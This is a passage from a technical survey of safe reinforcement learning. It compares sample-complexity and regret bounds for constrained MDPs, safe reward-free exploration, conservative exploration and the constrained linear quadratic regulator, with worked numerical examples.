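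Training the filter for 2 million simulated steps may be worthwhile for a faster and safer start on the road, if the simulator is accurate and each simulated step takes fewer resources than a step in the real car. In these experiments the simulator was also the environment, so there was no model mismatch. A designer can also reuse the filter for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. If the filter saved 50,000 steps on each task, and simulated and real steps counted equally, the savings would match its 2 million training steps after 40 tasks.

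## How many extra samples does safety require in theory?

An agent that already knows how a small system behaves needs no samples to act well within a safety limit. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the designer knows the transition probabilities, rewards and costs, a computer can find the best policy of a CMDP by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear limits. The unknowns are the occupancy measures xₕ(s, a), each of which is the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, point out that for a given model both the objective and the constraints are linear in these quantities. The problem is to

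maximise Σ r(s, a) · xₕ(s, a)
subject to Σ c(s, a) · xₕ(s, a) ≤ b,

where r is the reward, c the cost and b the budget for one episode. The sums run over all steps, states and actions, and further linear equations tie the probabilities at each step to those at the step before.

Suppose a delivery robot has an expected cost limit of 10 per trip. The short route earns 20 at an expected cost of 12, and the long route earns 10 at an expected cost of 7. The best policy takes the short route with probability 0.6, because 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 10, and earns 16 on average. Without the limit, the robot would earn 20. The safety limit thus reduces average earnings by 4, and this reduction is separate from the learning gap, which is zero before the first trip.

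Any extra samples that safety requires must then be due to not knowing the system. The theorems below cover the opposite extreme, a learner that starts with no dynamics model and estimates the transition probabilities by counting observed transitions. Most of them assume that the learner knows the rewards and costs, which are easier to learn. They do not cover the intermediate case, in which the designer has a nominal model.

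### Relaxed and strict feasibility

A learner that has only estimated the transition probabilities cannot know the exact expected cost of a policy. Theorists therefore distinguish two goals for the policy it returns. Let V_r(π) and V_c(π) be the expected reward and cost of policy π over one episode, and let V_r* be the reward of the best policy that stays within the budget. The two goals, each to be met with high probability, are:

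Relaxed feasibility: V_r(π) ≥ V_r* − ε and V_c(π) ≤ b + ε
Strict feasibility: V_r(π) ≥ V_r* − ε and V_c(π) ≤ b

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove how many episodes are enough for each, apart from constants and logarithms:

Relaxed: SAH³/ε²
Strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1. The Slater constant ζ is the budget minus the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve.

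With 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and ε = 1, the relaxed formula gives 1.6 million episodes, or 32 million environment steps. The strict formula gives 160 million episodes if ζ = 2 and 6.4 million if ζ = 10. The formulas omit constants and logarithms, so the ratios between these numbers are more informative than the numbers themselves.

The relaxed rate equals the known lower bound for learning without constraints, so in this sense a safety limit requires no extra samples if the returned policy may exceed it slightly. The theorem does not show a speed-up, although agents with filters or shields often learned faster in experiments. These results are compatible because the theorem covers the worst case over all tasks of a given size, and its learner has no filter that brings knowledge of the dynamics. Its episodes also always last H steps, so the agent never loses experience because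 a crash ended the episode early.

### The effect of the Slater constant

The strict bound is H²/ζ² times the relaxed one. For H = 20, that is a factor of 100 if ζ = 2 and a factor of 4 if ζ = 10. The factor cannot fall below 1, because ζ is at most b and b is at most H.

The extra samples are needed because of how accurately the learner has to estimate cost. Suppose the budget is 10, the best policy earns a reward of 20 and uses the whole budget, and the safest policy earns nothing. The learner knows expected costs only to within 0.1. Under relaxed feasibility with ε = 1, it can return the best policy, since exceeding the budget by 0.1 is allowed. Under strict feasibility, it has to aim for a cost 0.1 below the budget, which it can do by following the safest policy some of the time.

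If ζ = 2, the safest policy has a cost of 8, which is 2 less than the best one. To lower its average cost by 0.1, the learner has to use the safest policy in 5% of episodes, and so loses 5% of its return, or 1. If ζ = 10, the safest policy has a cost of 0, so the learner needs it in only 1% of episodes and loses 0.2. To lose no more than 1, the learner has to estimate costs to within 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, whereas relaxed feasibility allows an error of 1. Estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so the first case takes 100 times as many samples as relaxed feasibility, and the second takes 4 times as many.

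This argument shows why one way of being safe is expensive. That no cleverer method avoids the expense follows from a lower bound in Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. They study tasks without a fixed end and with a discount factor γ, so that 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of H. Their learner can query a simulator about any state and action. They construct SA + 1 tasks that share the same structure and differ only in certain transition probabilities. To be reliably safe and nearly optimal on all of them, a learner has to tell them apart, which in the worst case takes at least on the order of

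SA · ln(1/4δ) / (ε²ζ²(1 − γ)⁵)

samples, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The bound holds when ε and δ are small enough and γ is close enough to 1.

Liu, Li and Yang translate this result to episodes of fixed length, where it matches their own strict bound. The result also applies to a learner without a simulator, because a simulator can generate whole episodes one step at a time. Any method that beat the bound in the real system could therefore beat it in the simulator too, which the result rules out.

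Their algorithm takes the Slater constant ζ as an input. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner with a simulator can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 using about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) more samples. A smaller ζ also increases computing time. In each episode, the algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang repeatedly solves an unconstrained problem on its current model, and the number of repetitions grows as H⁶/(ζ⁴ε²). In the example with ε = 1, this gives about 4 million repetitions per episode for ζ = 2 and 6,400 for ζ = 10, again ignoring constant factors.

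In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) find the same gap between the two goals for tasks that go on forever and are scored by average reward per step. The strict bound is 1/ζ² times the relaxed one. ζ is now a margin per step, so a margin of 2 over 20 steps becomes 0.1 and the factor is again 100. They also prove lower bounds with the same factor, although one of these assumes that the learner samples every action in every state equally often.

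*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) allows infinitely many states, provided that the rewards, costs and transitions are linear in d known features. In both bounds, d² replaces SA, so neither depends on the number of states, but requiring strict feasibility still multiplies the bound by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²).

Having several constraints may widen the gap between the relaxed and strict bounds. For m constraints, Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, obtain a relaxed bound that grows with m and a strict bound that grows with m³. The cubic growth is probably avoidable, since they cite an older strict bound that grows only in proportion to m, though with one more factor of 1/(1 − γ). At an effective horizon of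 20 steps, the older bound is smaller when there are five or more constraints.

### A safe policy from unsafe learning

Strict feasibility concerns only the policy that the learner returns at the end. The method of Liu, Li and Yang explores by optimism, adding a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions and subtracting one from their estimated cost. It therefore tends to underestimate how dangerous those actions are. To compensate, it plans with a budget ζε/(2H) below the real one. With H = 20, ζ = 2 and ε = 1, the reduction is 0.05. Early in training, the bonuses can be far larger than that, so the agent may well exceed the real budget.

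The returned policy is also a mixture, which picks one of the policies from all the training episodes at random and follows it. If half of those policies have a safety cost of 12 per episode and the other half 6, the mixture averages 9 and satisfies a budget of 10, although half of the episodes exceeded it. In the strict setting, the bound on total violation first grows with the number of episodes and later falls, as cautious episodes offset the earlier excesses.

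*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways of counting violations during learning. A cumulative count sums expected cost minus budget over the episodes, so episodes under budget offset episodes over it. With a budget of 10, an agent that alternates between policies with expected costs of 12 and 8 has a cumulative violation of zero. A hard count adds only the positive values, so the same agent accumulates an average of 1 per episode. The strictest requirement is a hard count of zero, meaning every policy the agent uses during learning has an expected cost within the budget.

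Methods that rely on a simulator do not show how many extra samples safe exploration requires, because they can try dangerous actions without harming anyone. Vaswani and colleagues, for example, draw the same number of samples for every action in every state, including the most dangerous ones. An agent in the real system could not collect its data this way.

An agent that starts with no information cannot tell which first action is safe, so it needs a safe baseline policy to meet the strictest requirement, zero violations. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the agent knows a policy that stays strictly below the budget, it can avoid all violations with high probability while its regret over K episodes grows only as √K. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, the paper's method keeps the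 total violation below a fixed bound, however long training lasts, but not at zero.

### SWEET

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) makes the boldest claim in this literature. Its method, SWEET, has two phases. In the first, the agent explores within a cost limit τ and receives no reward. In the second, it stops exploring and is given any reward function and a possibly different safety limit. It must then use what it has learned to compute a safe policy within ε of the best. Huang and colleagues scale rewards and costs so that their total over an episode is at most 1.

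The agent is given a margin κ and a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most τ − κ. After each episode, it updates its estimate of the transition probabilities. It also calculates an uncertainty U(π) for every policy π, which is an upper limit on the error in the model's prediction of that policy's reward or cost. U(π) shrinks as the agent collects data on the states and actions that π visits.

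The version for finitely many states then decides which policies the agent may use. As long as the baseline's estimated cost plus its uncertainty is at least τ − κ/2, the agent may use only the baseline. Afterwards it may use any policy for which

estimated cost + U(π) ≤ τ.

Because U covers the largest possible error, the true cost of every permitted policy is within the limit. For example, suppose τ is 0.5 and the baseline's cost is 0.3, so κ = 0.2. The agent has to follow the baseline until the sum falls below 0.4, which is certain to happen once the uncertainty is below 0.05. After that, the agent may use a policy with an estimated cost of 0.35 and an uncertainty of 0.10, but not one with the same estimated cost and an uncertainty of 0.20, even though the second may be just as safe.

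The agent chooses the permitted policy with the largest uncertainty, because data from that policy reduce the model's error most. Exploration ends when this uncertainty falls below a threshold. In the second phase, the agent maximises estimated reward while keeping estimated cost plus uncertainty within the new limit.

The agent has to learn about policies that it may not use alone, which it can do by mixing them with the baseline. Suppose the estimated cost plus uncertainty is 0.38 for the baseline and 0.98 for a reckless policy. To stay within a limit of 0.5, the agent can give the reckless policy a weight of at most 0.12/0.60, or one fifth. Huang and colleagues define the uncertainty to be concave, which means that a mixture is at least as uncertain as the weighted average of its parts. The uncertainty of the reckless policy is therefore at most five times that of the mixture that just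 reaches the limit. The agent can thus learn about the reckless policy without ever using it alone, but it gathers the data more slowly, especially when the baseline is close to the limit.

This works only because the limit applies to expected cost. The argument would not help a drone that must never hit a wall.

### Where the safety margins enter

For finitely many states, the theorem limits the number of exploration episodes to the order of

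HSA(S + log(1/δ)) · [ 1/(Δ²u²) + 1/κ² ].

Δ is the Slater constant of the exploration limit in the scaled units, so Δ = ζ/H. The second phase requires accuracy u = min(ε/2, Δ_min/2, εΔ_min/5, τ/4, κ/16), where Δ_min is the smallest Slater constant that any of the limits may have.

The term 1/κ² belongs largely to the opening period, when the agent has to follow the baseline until it has measured the baseline's cost closely enough. This term does not depend on ε, so it matters little when the target is demanding. The term 1/(Δ²u²) does depend on ε, and the margins multiply it. Huang and colleagues distinguish three cases, given here without logarithms:

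- No safety limit in either phase: HS²A/ε²
- A limit during exploration only: (HS²A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)
- Limits in both phases: (HS²A/Δ²) · (1/(ε²Δ_min²) + 1/κ²)

The first rate matches the best known for reward-free exploration without a limit. If the margins are fixed numbers, the other two rates differ from it only by constant factors, which is what "nearly no additional sample complexity" means. Those factors can be large, and Huang and colleagues themselves call 1/Δ² a "blow-up factor". The table shows this factor for the earlier example of 20-step episodes. It assumes that the limits in both phases have the same Slater constant and that ε is small enough for the first term to dominate.

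| Setting | Factor relative to no limit | ζ = 2 | ζ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility (Liu, Li and Yang) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict feasibility (Liu, Li and Yang) | H²/ζ² | 100 | 4 |
| SWEET, limit during exploration only | 1/Δ² | 100 | 4 |
| SWEET, limits in both phases | 1/(Δ²Δ_min²) | 10,000 | 16 |

Read this way, SWEET does not contradict the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues. If the returned policy must be safe, SWEET's guarantee contains at least as many factors of the Slater constant as the lower bound requires. The lower bound does not apply when only the exploration must be safe, because it concerns learners that must return a safe policy. SWEET's title is therefore misleading for tasks with narrow safety margins, though it is accurate for tasks with wide ones.

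The factors in the SWEET rows are also only upper bounds. Nobody has shown that safe reward-free exploration needs 10,000 times as many episodes in the last case, and a better method or proof might reduce that number. The second row is more certain because it has a matching lower bound.

The baseline's margin matters more in SWEET's other version, which handles very large numbers of states. It assumes that unknown features of dimension d determine the transitions. Its bound is

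H³d⁴A² log(1/δ) · [ 1/(κ²Δ²u²) + 1/κ⁴ ],

where u is much the same as before. κ now multiplies the leading term as well. The reason is probably that this version needs random actions to discover the features. At two steps of an episode, the agent acts at random with probability κ/6, so a baseline with κ = 0.12 allows a random action only 2% of the time at each of these steps.

For generous margins, this bound is lower than earlier ones for learning without a limit. This isn't evidence that safety speeds up learning, because the improvement comes from the method and its analysis. Huang and colleagues obtain the lower rate by setting the cost to zero and the margins to 1, which removes the safety requirement.

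### Regret when every episode must be safe

For agents that have to stay within budget in every episode, regret bounds depend on the baseline's margin g, the budget minus the baseline's expected cost. Yu and colleagues compare three algorithms that have no violations, with high probability, and give their regret over K episodes up to logarithms:

| Algorithm | Regret |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (Liu, Zhou and colleagues) | H³√(S³AK) / g |
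| DOPE | H³√(S²AK) / g |
| DOPE+ (Yu and colleagues) | H^2.5 √(S²AK) / g |

All three are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. DOPE+ plans with

pessimistic cost = average observed cost + allowance for noise + allowance for errors in the estimated transitions.

If a policy's total pessimistic cost is within the budget, so is its true expected cost. The last allowance must be large enough to cover the error, but a larger one rules out more policies and raises the regret. DOPE+ improves on DOPE by tightening this allowance, with a main coefficient of 8√H instead of 2H, which is a clear gain for long episodes. At H = 20, however, the coefficient only falls from 40 to about 36, and the new allowance has additional terms with large constants, so the better rate may not mean faster learning on a short task.

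With a budget of 10, a baseline that uses 9 leaves a margin of 1, and one that uses 5 leaves a margin of 5. The regret bound is five times as large for the first baseline. Since average regret per episode falls with the square root of the number of episodes, K, the agent with the first baseline may need 25 times as many episodes to reach the same average.

These bounds do not depend on the baseline's reward. A robot that stands still may earn no reward, but if it also incurs no safety cost, its margin is the entire budget. By this measure it is a better baseline than a skilled policy that uses nearly all of the budget. The margin g can never exceed ζ, the margin of the safest policy.

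Regret bounds also allow a comparison with strict feasibility. If the agent returns a random choice from its past policies, the expected shortfall of that choice is the regret divided by K. For DOPE+ to bring this down to ε takes about

K = S²AH⁵/(ε²g²)

episodes. The strict bound of Liu, Li and Yang was SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). When the baseline is the safest policy there is, so that g = ζ, the two differ by a factor of S. On the best known guarantees, then, staying within budget in every episode takes at most S times as many episodes as merely ending with a safe policy, apart from constants and logarithms. Whether the factor is necessary is open. The lower bound that Yu and colleagues cite for regret is H^1.5 √(SAK), which comes from learning without constraints and contains no margin at all.

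None of these results extends to a budget of zero, which forbids every failure. No baseline can fall below that budget, so g and ζ are both zero and the bounds become infinite. Oh and colleagues' theorem on perfect filters covers this case but does not address the speed of learning.

### Conservative exploration

The dependence on the margin is milder when the agent's only duty is not to perform much worse than an existing policy. This is conservative exploration, and it suits an engineer who wants to replace a working controller with a better one without a bad period in between. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces the idea with a condition that has to hold at every time t:

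total reward up to t ≥ (1 − α) · t · (baseline's reward per round).

Suppose the baseline earns 10 per round and α is 0.1. After nine rounds with the baseline, the agent has earned 90, which is all the condition requires after ten rounds, so it may earn nothing in the tenth. Following the baseline builds up a reserve that the agent can use for experiments, some of which can go very badly.

Li and colleagues object that such a condition does not protect any single episode. If a robot damages itself while learning to walk, its earlier successes do not undo the damage. Li and colleagues therefore require the expected reward of every episode to stay above a threshold, which is the baseline's expected reward minus a tolerance κ. The agent cannot use reward from earlier episodes to make up for a bad one. At each step, their algorithm StepMix takes an action from an optimistic policy with some probability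 and from the baseline otherwise. A pessimistic estimate of the mixture's return limits that probability, which can rise as the model improves.

The regret of StepMix, again up to constants and logarithms, is

√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀/κ²,

where Δ₀ is the amount by which the baseline falls short of the best policy. The first term is the best possible rate without any constraint. The second is the price of caution, and it does not grow with K. In the bounds for DOPE and its relatives, by contrast, a small margin multiplies the regret for as long as learning continues.

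This difference seems to come from what the limit applies to. Here the limit is a minimum on the reward itself, so the agent moves away from the limit as it improves, and the best policy satisfies it with room to spare. The safety cost, as defined earlier, is therefore zero. When the limit is on a separate cost, the best safe policy often uses the whole budget, as in the delivery robot example. The agent then has to approach the limit as it learns, and it needs accurate cost estimates until the end of learning.

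The second term can be large even though it is fixed. With 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, Δ₀ = 5 and κ = 2, it is 2 million, and the first term does not exceed it until about 2.5 million episodes. For roughly the first 600,000 episodes, the whole bound exceeds the regret of following the baseline and never learning, so it is uninformative for that period. If κ is 0.5, the first term does not exceed the second until about 640 million episodes. These figures omit constants too.

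Some extra samples are unavoidable. Li and colleagues cite a lower bound, proved for the weaker condition on total reward, whose second term is H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)). The second term in their own result is larger by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/κ. They describe this as a small constant factor, but with Δ₀ = 5 it is 3.5 for κ = 2 and 11 for κ = 0.5. StepMix is therefore close to the best possible when the baseline is good or the tolerance is wide, but this is less clear when the baseline is poor and the tolerance is narrow.

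Li and colleagues also consider the case where the baseline can't be written down but there are records of a safe policy in operation, such as a human operator's logs. The agent first extracts an approximately safe policy from the records and then proceeds as before. They prove that similar safety and regret guarantees hold if the dataset is large enough. The samples in the dataset do not count towards K, although they also had to be collected.

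## Can a safety constraint speed up learning of unknown dynamics?

In the theorems on finite CMDPs, a safety constraint at best left the number of samples needed unchanged. When the state is continuous, a constraint can speed up learning, because a controller that obeys it sometimes takes actions that reveal more about the dynamics. Schiffer and Janson prove this for one of the simplest continuous problems, the one-dimensional linear quadratic regulator.

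### Two unknown numbers

The state x is a single number, such as the difference between a room's temperature and the desired one. The action u is the amount of heating, or of cooling if u is negative. The next state is

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + wₜ,

where w is random noise that averages zero. Each step costs qx² + ru², so the controller has to balance comfort against energy use. If a and b are known and there is no safety limit, the best controller for a long run is u = −Kx, with a value of K that follows from a, b, q and r.

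The learner knows q and r but not a and b. It must keep the expected next state between two limits:

D_L ≤ axₜ + buₜ ≤ D_U.

Schiffer and Janson limit the expected state because no action can guarantee that the actual state stays within fixed bounds when the noise is unbounded. If the noise is bounded, a limit on the actual state is equivalent to a tighter limit on the expected state. For example, with noise of up to 0.5 degrees in either direction, keeping the actual temperature within 2 degrees of the target means keeping the expected temperature within 1.5 degrees.

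### Why a linear controller learns too little

Under the controller u = −Kx, the next state is (a − bK)xₜ + wₜ. However long the controller runs, only a − bK can be estimated from its data. If K = 0.5, a system with a = 1 and b = 1 behaves exactly like one with a = 1.2 and b = 1.4, because a − 0.5b is 0.5 in both.

The two systems nevertheless need different controllers. If q = r, the best K is about 0.62 for the first and 0.65 for the second. Their safe actions also differ. If the expected next state must not exceed 0.4, a learner at x = 2 needs an action of −1.6 or lower in the first system and −1.43 or lower in the second.

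The usual remedy is to add noise to the action, so that u is no longer a fixed multiple of x. This makes a and b identifiable, but the noise wastes energy and disturbs the state.

### What the limit reveals

With the upper limit of 0.4, the linear controller is safe in both systems for states up to 0.8, because the expected next state is 0.5x. At x = 1, its action of −0.5 would lead to an expected state of 0.5, so the learner has to apply −0.6 instead. The expected next state is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in the first system and 1.2 − 0.84 = 0.36 in the second, so the data can distinguish the two systems.

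| State | Action | Expected next state if a = 1, b = 1 | Expected next state if a = 1.2, b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | −1.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −2.60 | 0.40 | −0.04 |

A learner that could not rule out either system would choose these actions, because each is the smallest correction that is safe in both. Larger states are more informative. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the difference of 0.04 at x = 1 reaches twice the standard error of the average after about 2,500 visits. At x = 2, about 70 visits are enough.

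When the state x is above 0.8, the action is 0.4 − x, so the expected next state is (a − b)x + 0.4b. The slope of this line is a − b and its intercept is 0.4b, so the learner can find a and b without adding any noise of its own.

An unconstrained learner could get the same information by occasionally switching from K = 0.5 to K = 0.7, which would also reveal a − 0.7b. But departing from its best controller would raise its cost. The safe learner departs from a straight line only where the best safe controller does too. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration" in the first of their two papers on this problem, from 2024.

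### Why a limit makes model errors more costly

Learning a and b faster does not necessarily lower the regret, because model errors increase the loss more near a limit. In the earlier one-step example, the loss was the squared distance between the next state and 1.2, and the limit was 1. Without the limit, missing the target by 0.01 adds a loss of 0.01² = 0.0001. With the limit, a learner that stops 0.01 short of it has a loss of 0.21² instead of 0.2², an increase of 0.0041. The limit makes the loss from small errors grow in proportion to their size rather than their square.

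This difference is enough to change the rate at which regret grows. Suppose a learner explores for N steps, losing a fixed amount at each, and then relies on its estimate for the rest of T steps. The error of that estimate is about 1/√N. Leaving out constants, the total loss is

N + T/N without a limit, and
N + T/√N with a limit that binds.

The first sum is smallest when N is about T^(1/2), and the second when N is about T^(2/3). Regret grows at the same rates, so over a million steps it is about 1,000 for the first learner and 10,000 for the second. To reach an average regret of 0.01 per step, the first learner needs about 10,000 steps and the second about a million.

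### Exploring with added noise

Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, describe safety and exploration as "fundamentally at odds". Their learner, which can handle any number of state variables, starts with rough estimates of the dynamics and bounds on the errors. It designs a controller that would keep every system within those bounds safe even with some extra noise, then adds that noise to the actions to learn.

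Here the limit slows learning. The estimation error is inversely proportional to the size of the added noise, so a learner that can add only half as much noise needs about four times as many steps for the same error. In a simulation with two state variables, Dean and colleagues found that tighter limits on the state reduced the largest noise the controller could tolerate.

Their theorem bounds the cost of the learner's final controller. Schiffer and Janson say the method has regret of order T^(2/3). The calculation above gives the same order if the learner explores for about T^(2/3) steps and then uses the final controller, assuming that the cost of the safety margins shrinks in proportion to the model error. Dean and colleagues say this cost is hard to characterise in general.

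*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) improves the controller during learning and proves the T^(2/3) rate directly. Its algorithm works in episodes that double in length. In an episode of L steps, it adds noise for L^(2/3) steps, updates the model, and then acts without added noise. In an episode of a million steps, it explores for only about 10,000.

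Switching between two controllers can break a limit even if each is safe on its own, because the current state still reflects earlier actions. The algorithm therefore changes the controller gradually, passing through an intermediate one that belongs to both the old and the new set of safe controllers.

Li and colleagues note that their rate is worse than the T^(1/2) achieved without constraints, and they call for research on lower bounds. At the time, the slower rate might have been unavoidable for any safe learner.

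### When the limit binds and when it barely matters

Schiffer and Janson (2024) proved a T^(1/2) regret bound in one dimension, but only if the noise often pushes the state far enough for the safety limit to matter. For other noise distributions, they proved only T^(2/3). Their 2025 paper removes the condition on the noise by treating the two cases separately.

The algorithm first explores for about √T steps, which reduces the error in its estimates of a and b to about T^(−1/4). It then calculates the best unconstrained controller for these estimates and checks whether noise could push the state to where this controller would break the limit. In the running example, a controller with K = 0.5 would break the limit of 0.4 only from states above 0.8. A safe learner keeps the expected state at or below 0.4, so it can reach such a state only if the noise can exceed 0.4.

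If the noise never exceeds 0.4, or does so only slightly, the algorithm uses the unconstrained controller and corrects its action when necessary. The share of steps that need a correction is at most of order T^(−1/4), and each correction adds a cost of the same order. Over T steps, the total is

T · T^(−1/4) · T^(−1/4) = T^(1/2).

If all constants are 1, this means correcting about 3% of the actions over a million steps, at a cost of about 0.03 each, or about 1,000 in total. The limit provides little information in this case, but the learner doesn't need much.

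If the noise is larger, the state passes 0.8 in a constant fraction of steps, so the limit keeps providing information. The error and the cost of the safety margin at each step t both fall to about 1/√t, and the cost totals about 2,000 over a million steps. If the error stayed at the 0.03 left by the initial exploration, the total would be about 30,000.

Some of the exploration is built into the algorithm's design. Within the range of error around its estimate, the algorithm chooses the values of a and b that make the controller reach the limit most easily.

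By this calculation, a binding limit lets the learner identify the system much more accurately. After a million steps, an unconstrained learner that explored for the best number of steps would know a and b to within about 0.03, and the safe learner to within about 0.001. Both learners still have regret of the same order, because the safe learner needs the extra accuracy to keep its safety margin small.

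Schiffer and Janson point out that no algorithm can in general achieve regret of lower order than T^(1/2), because a problem with very wide limits is effectively unconstrained, and T^(1/2) is the known lower bound for unconstrained problems. This leaves open whether a binding limit could lower the regret further. Their definition of regret would not reveal such an advantage, because it compares the learner's actual cost with the expected cost of the comparison controller. Chance alone can make the two differ by an amount of order T^(1/2), even if the learner knows a and b from the start.

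### Safety from the first step

As in a finite CMDP, a learner without prior information cannot tell which first action is safe. At x = 1, the action −0.6 meets the limit of 0.4 if a and b are both 1, but if b were 0.1, the expected next state would be 0.94, which exceeds the limit. Schiffer and Janson therefore assume that the learner starts with an uncertainty set, made up of a known range for a and another for b.

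They also assume a known initial controller that keeps the expected next state at least b/log T away from both limits, which is about 0.07b when T is a million steps. During the initial exploration, the algorithm randomly adds or subtracts 0.07 from the controller's action, which moves the expected next state by exactly this margin.

Afterwards the algorithm acts as its own safety filter. At each step it calculates the smallest and largest actions that are safe for every a and b within the current error, and limits its preferred action to that range. The range widens as the error shrinks. The probability of breaking the limit at any point in the run falls faster than 1/T.

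Li and colleagues similarly assume that the initial uncertainty set is small enough for a single linear controller to stabilise every system in it, and that at least one linear controller satisfies the limits with some margin. If the set is too large but the designer has a safe policy, the learner can first follow that policy to narrow the set.

### The comparison controller

The earlier T^(2/3) results compare the learner with the best safe linear controller, while Schiffer and Janson compare it with the best truncated linear controller, which adjusts −Kx where needed to stay within the limits. The difference in cost between these two controllers can be larger than the regret. Suppose a, b, q and r are all 1, the noise is normal with variance 1, and the limits are −4 and 4. The only safe linear controller has K = 1, which makes a − bK zero, and its average cost is 2 per step.

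A truncated controller can use K = 0.62, the best value when there is no limit, which has a cost of 1.62 per step. It would need a correction only at states beyond about 10.5, almost ten standard deviations from zero. A learner that always used K = 1 would have zero expected regret against the best safe linear controller, but its regret against the truncated controller would be about 380,000 over a million steps.

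The older standard is less weak when the noise is bounded, because more than one linear controller may then be safe. Dean and colleagues and Li and colleagues both assume bounded noise. Li and colleagues also obtain the T^(2/3) rate against a particular robust model predictive controller, which does not have to be linear. It is still an open question whether a learner can achieve either rate against the best of all safe controllers.

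### Conditions and constants

Schiffer and Janson assume that the learner knows the distribution of the noise, which the algorithm needs to decide whether the limit will bind. A designer may not know this distribution when the noise comes from gusts of wind, for example. The algorithm also uses the total number of steps, T, to set the length of the initial exploration. The theorem covers only limits on the state, though Schiffer and Janson expect that minor changes to the algorithm would also cover limits on the action.

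The rate also leaves out constants and powers of log T. One lemma in the proof requires the estimates of a and b to be within 1/(log T)^46 of the true values. If the initial exploration leaves an error of T^(−1/4), this condition holds only once T exceeds roughly 10^574. The theorem therefore does not show that a safety limit helps in a run of realistic length, though a more careful proof might need far fewer steps, and the algorithm may work well long before the proof applies.

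The bound of Li and colleagues shows how quickly such factors can grow with the number of variables. It includes the factor

(n²m² + n^2.5 m^1.5) · √(mn + k),

where n is the number of state variables, m the number of action variables and k the number of limits. With one of each variable and four limits, this is about 4.5. With twelve state variables and four action variables, as in the quadrotor study, and an upper and a lower limit on each, it is about 56,000.

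### More than one dimension

With several state variables, a learner may be unable to return to the safe region in one step. A car's brakes, for example, change its speed at once but its position only later. If the noise is also unbounded, Schiffer and Janson see no clear definition of safety. They expect their results to extend easily if the learner can return in one step and the limits are symmetric, but leave open whether T^(1/2) is possible for all noise distributions.

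Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, achieve regret of order T^(1/2) in any number of dimensions by changing the definition of safety. They assume normal noise and require the system to keep to each limit with probability at least 1 − δ at every step. Once the system is in a steady state, this requirement is equivalent to a limit on its variance. For example, a normally distributed quantity with mean zero must have a variance of at most 0.37 to stay below 1 with a probability of at least 95%.

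The learner needs a linear controller known to stabilise the system and meet the limits with room to spare. It repeatedly calculates an optimistic target for the variances and covariances of the states and actions, then mixes in the safe controller's values until the result is certain to meet the limits. Suppose the variance, including an allowance for model error, is 0.40 for the optimistic target and 0.25 for the safe controller. The optimistic target can have a weight of 0.8 if the limit is at least 0.37, because 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.37.

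The limit does not help this learner explore, since the learning comes from random noise added to the actions, mainly during an opening period of about √T steps. The allowance for model error also depends only on the combinations of states and actions that the chosen policy produces. For example, a learner that uses K = 0.5 can estimate a − 0.5b accurately even if it does not know a and b separately, and that is enough to predict how the controller will behave.

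This result is therefore evidence that a safe learner can match the unconstrained rate without free exploration, though under a weaker standard. Hutchinson and colleagues compare their learner only with linear controllers that meet the same probabilistic limits. With δ = 0.05, the system could break a given limit in an average of 50,000 of a million steps and still count as safe. Hutchinson and colleagues consider it unclear whether Schiffer and Janson's approach extends beyond one dimension.

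## What does an incomplete or wrong model cost?

A safe learner with an incomplete model has to take its first samples near its starting point, even if nothing there helps with the task. Schiffer and Janson's learner had to estimate only two numbers, and data from any state helped. The dynamics of a drone or a car usually change from one region to another, so measurements in one region give less information about the next.

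Most methods for this case start with a small region, or a small set of policies, known in advance to be safe. The agent gathers data there to make its model less uncertain, the method adds whatever can be shown to be safe with the improved model, and the process repeats. Until the region or set includes the best safe behaviour, the agent gets less return than it safely could, and the steps that enlarge it may contribute nothing to the task.

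### Known transitions and unknown hazards

The cycle is easiest to follow when the agent knows where each action leads but not which places are dangerous. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause worked on this case in 2016. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, by Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, says the 2016 method used Gaussian processes and assumed a known transition model.

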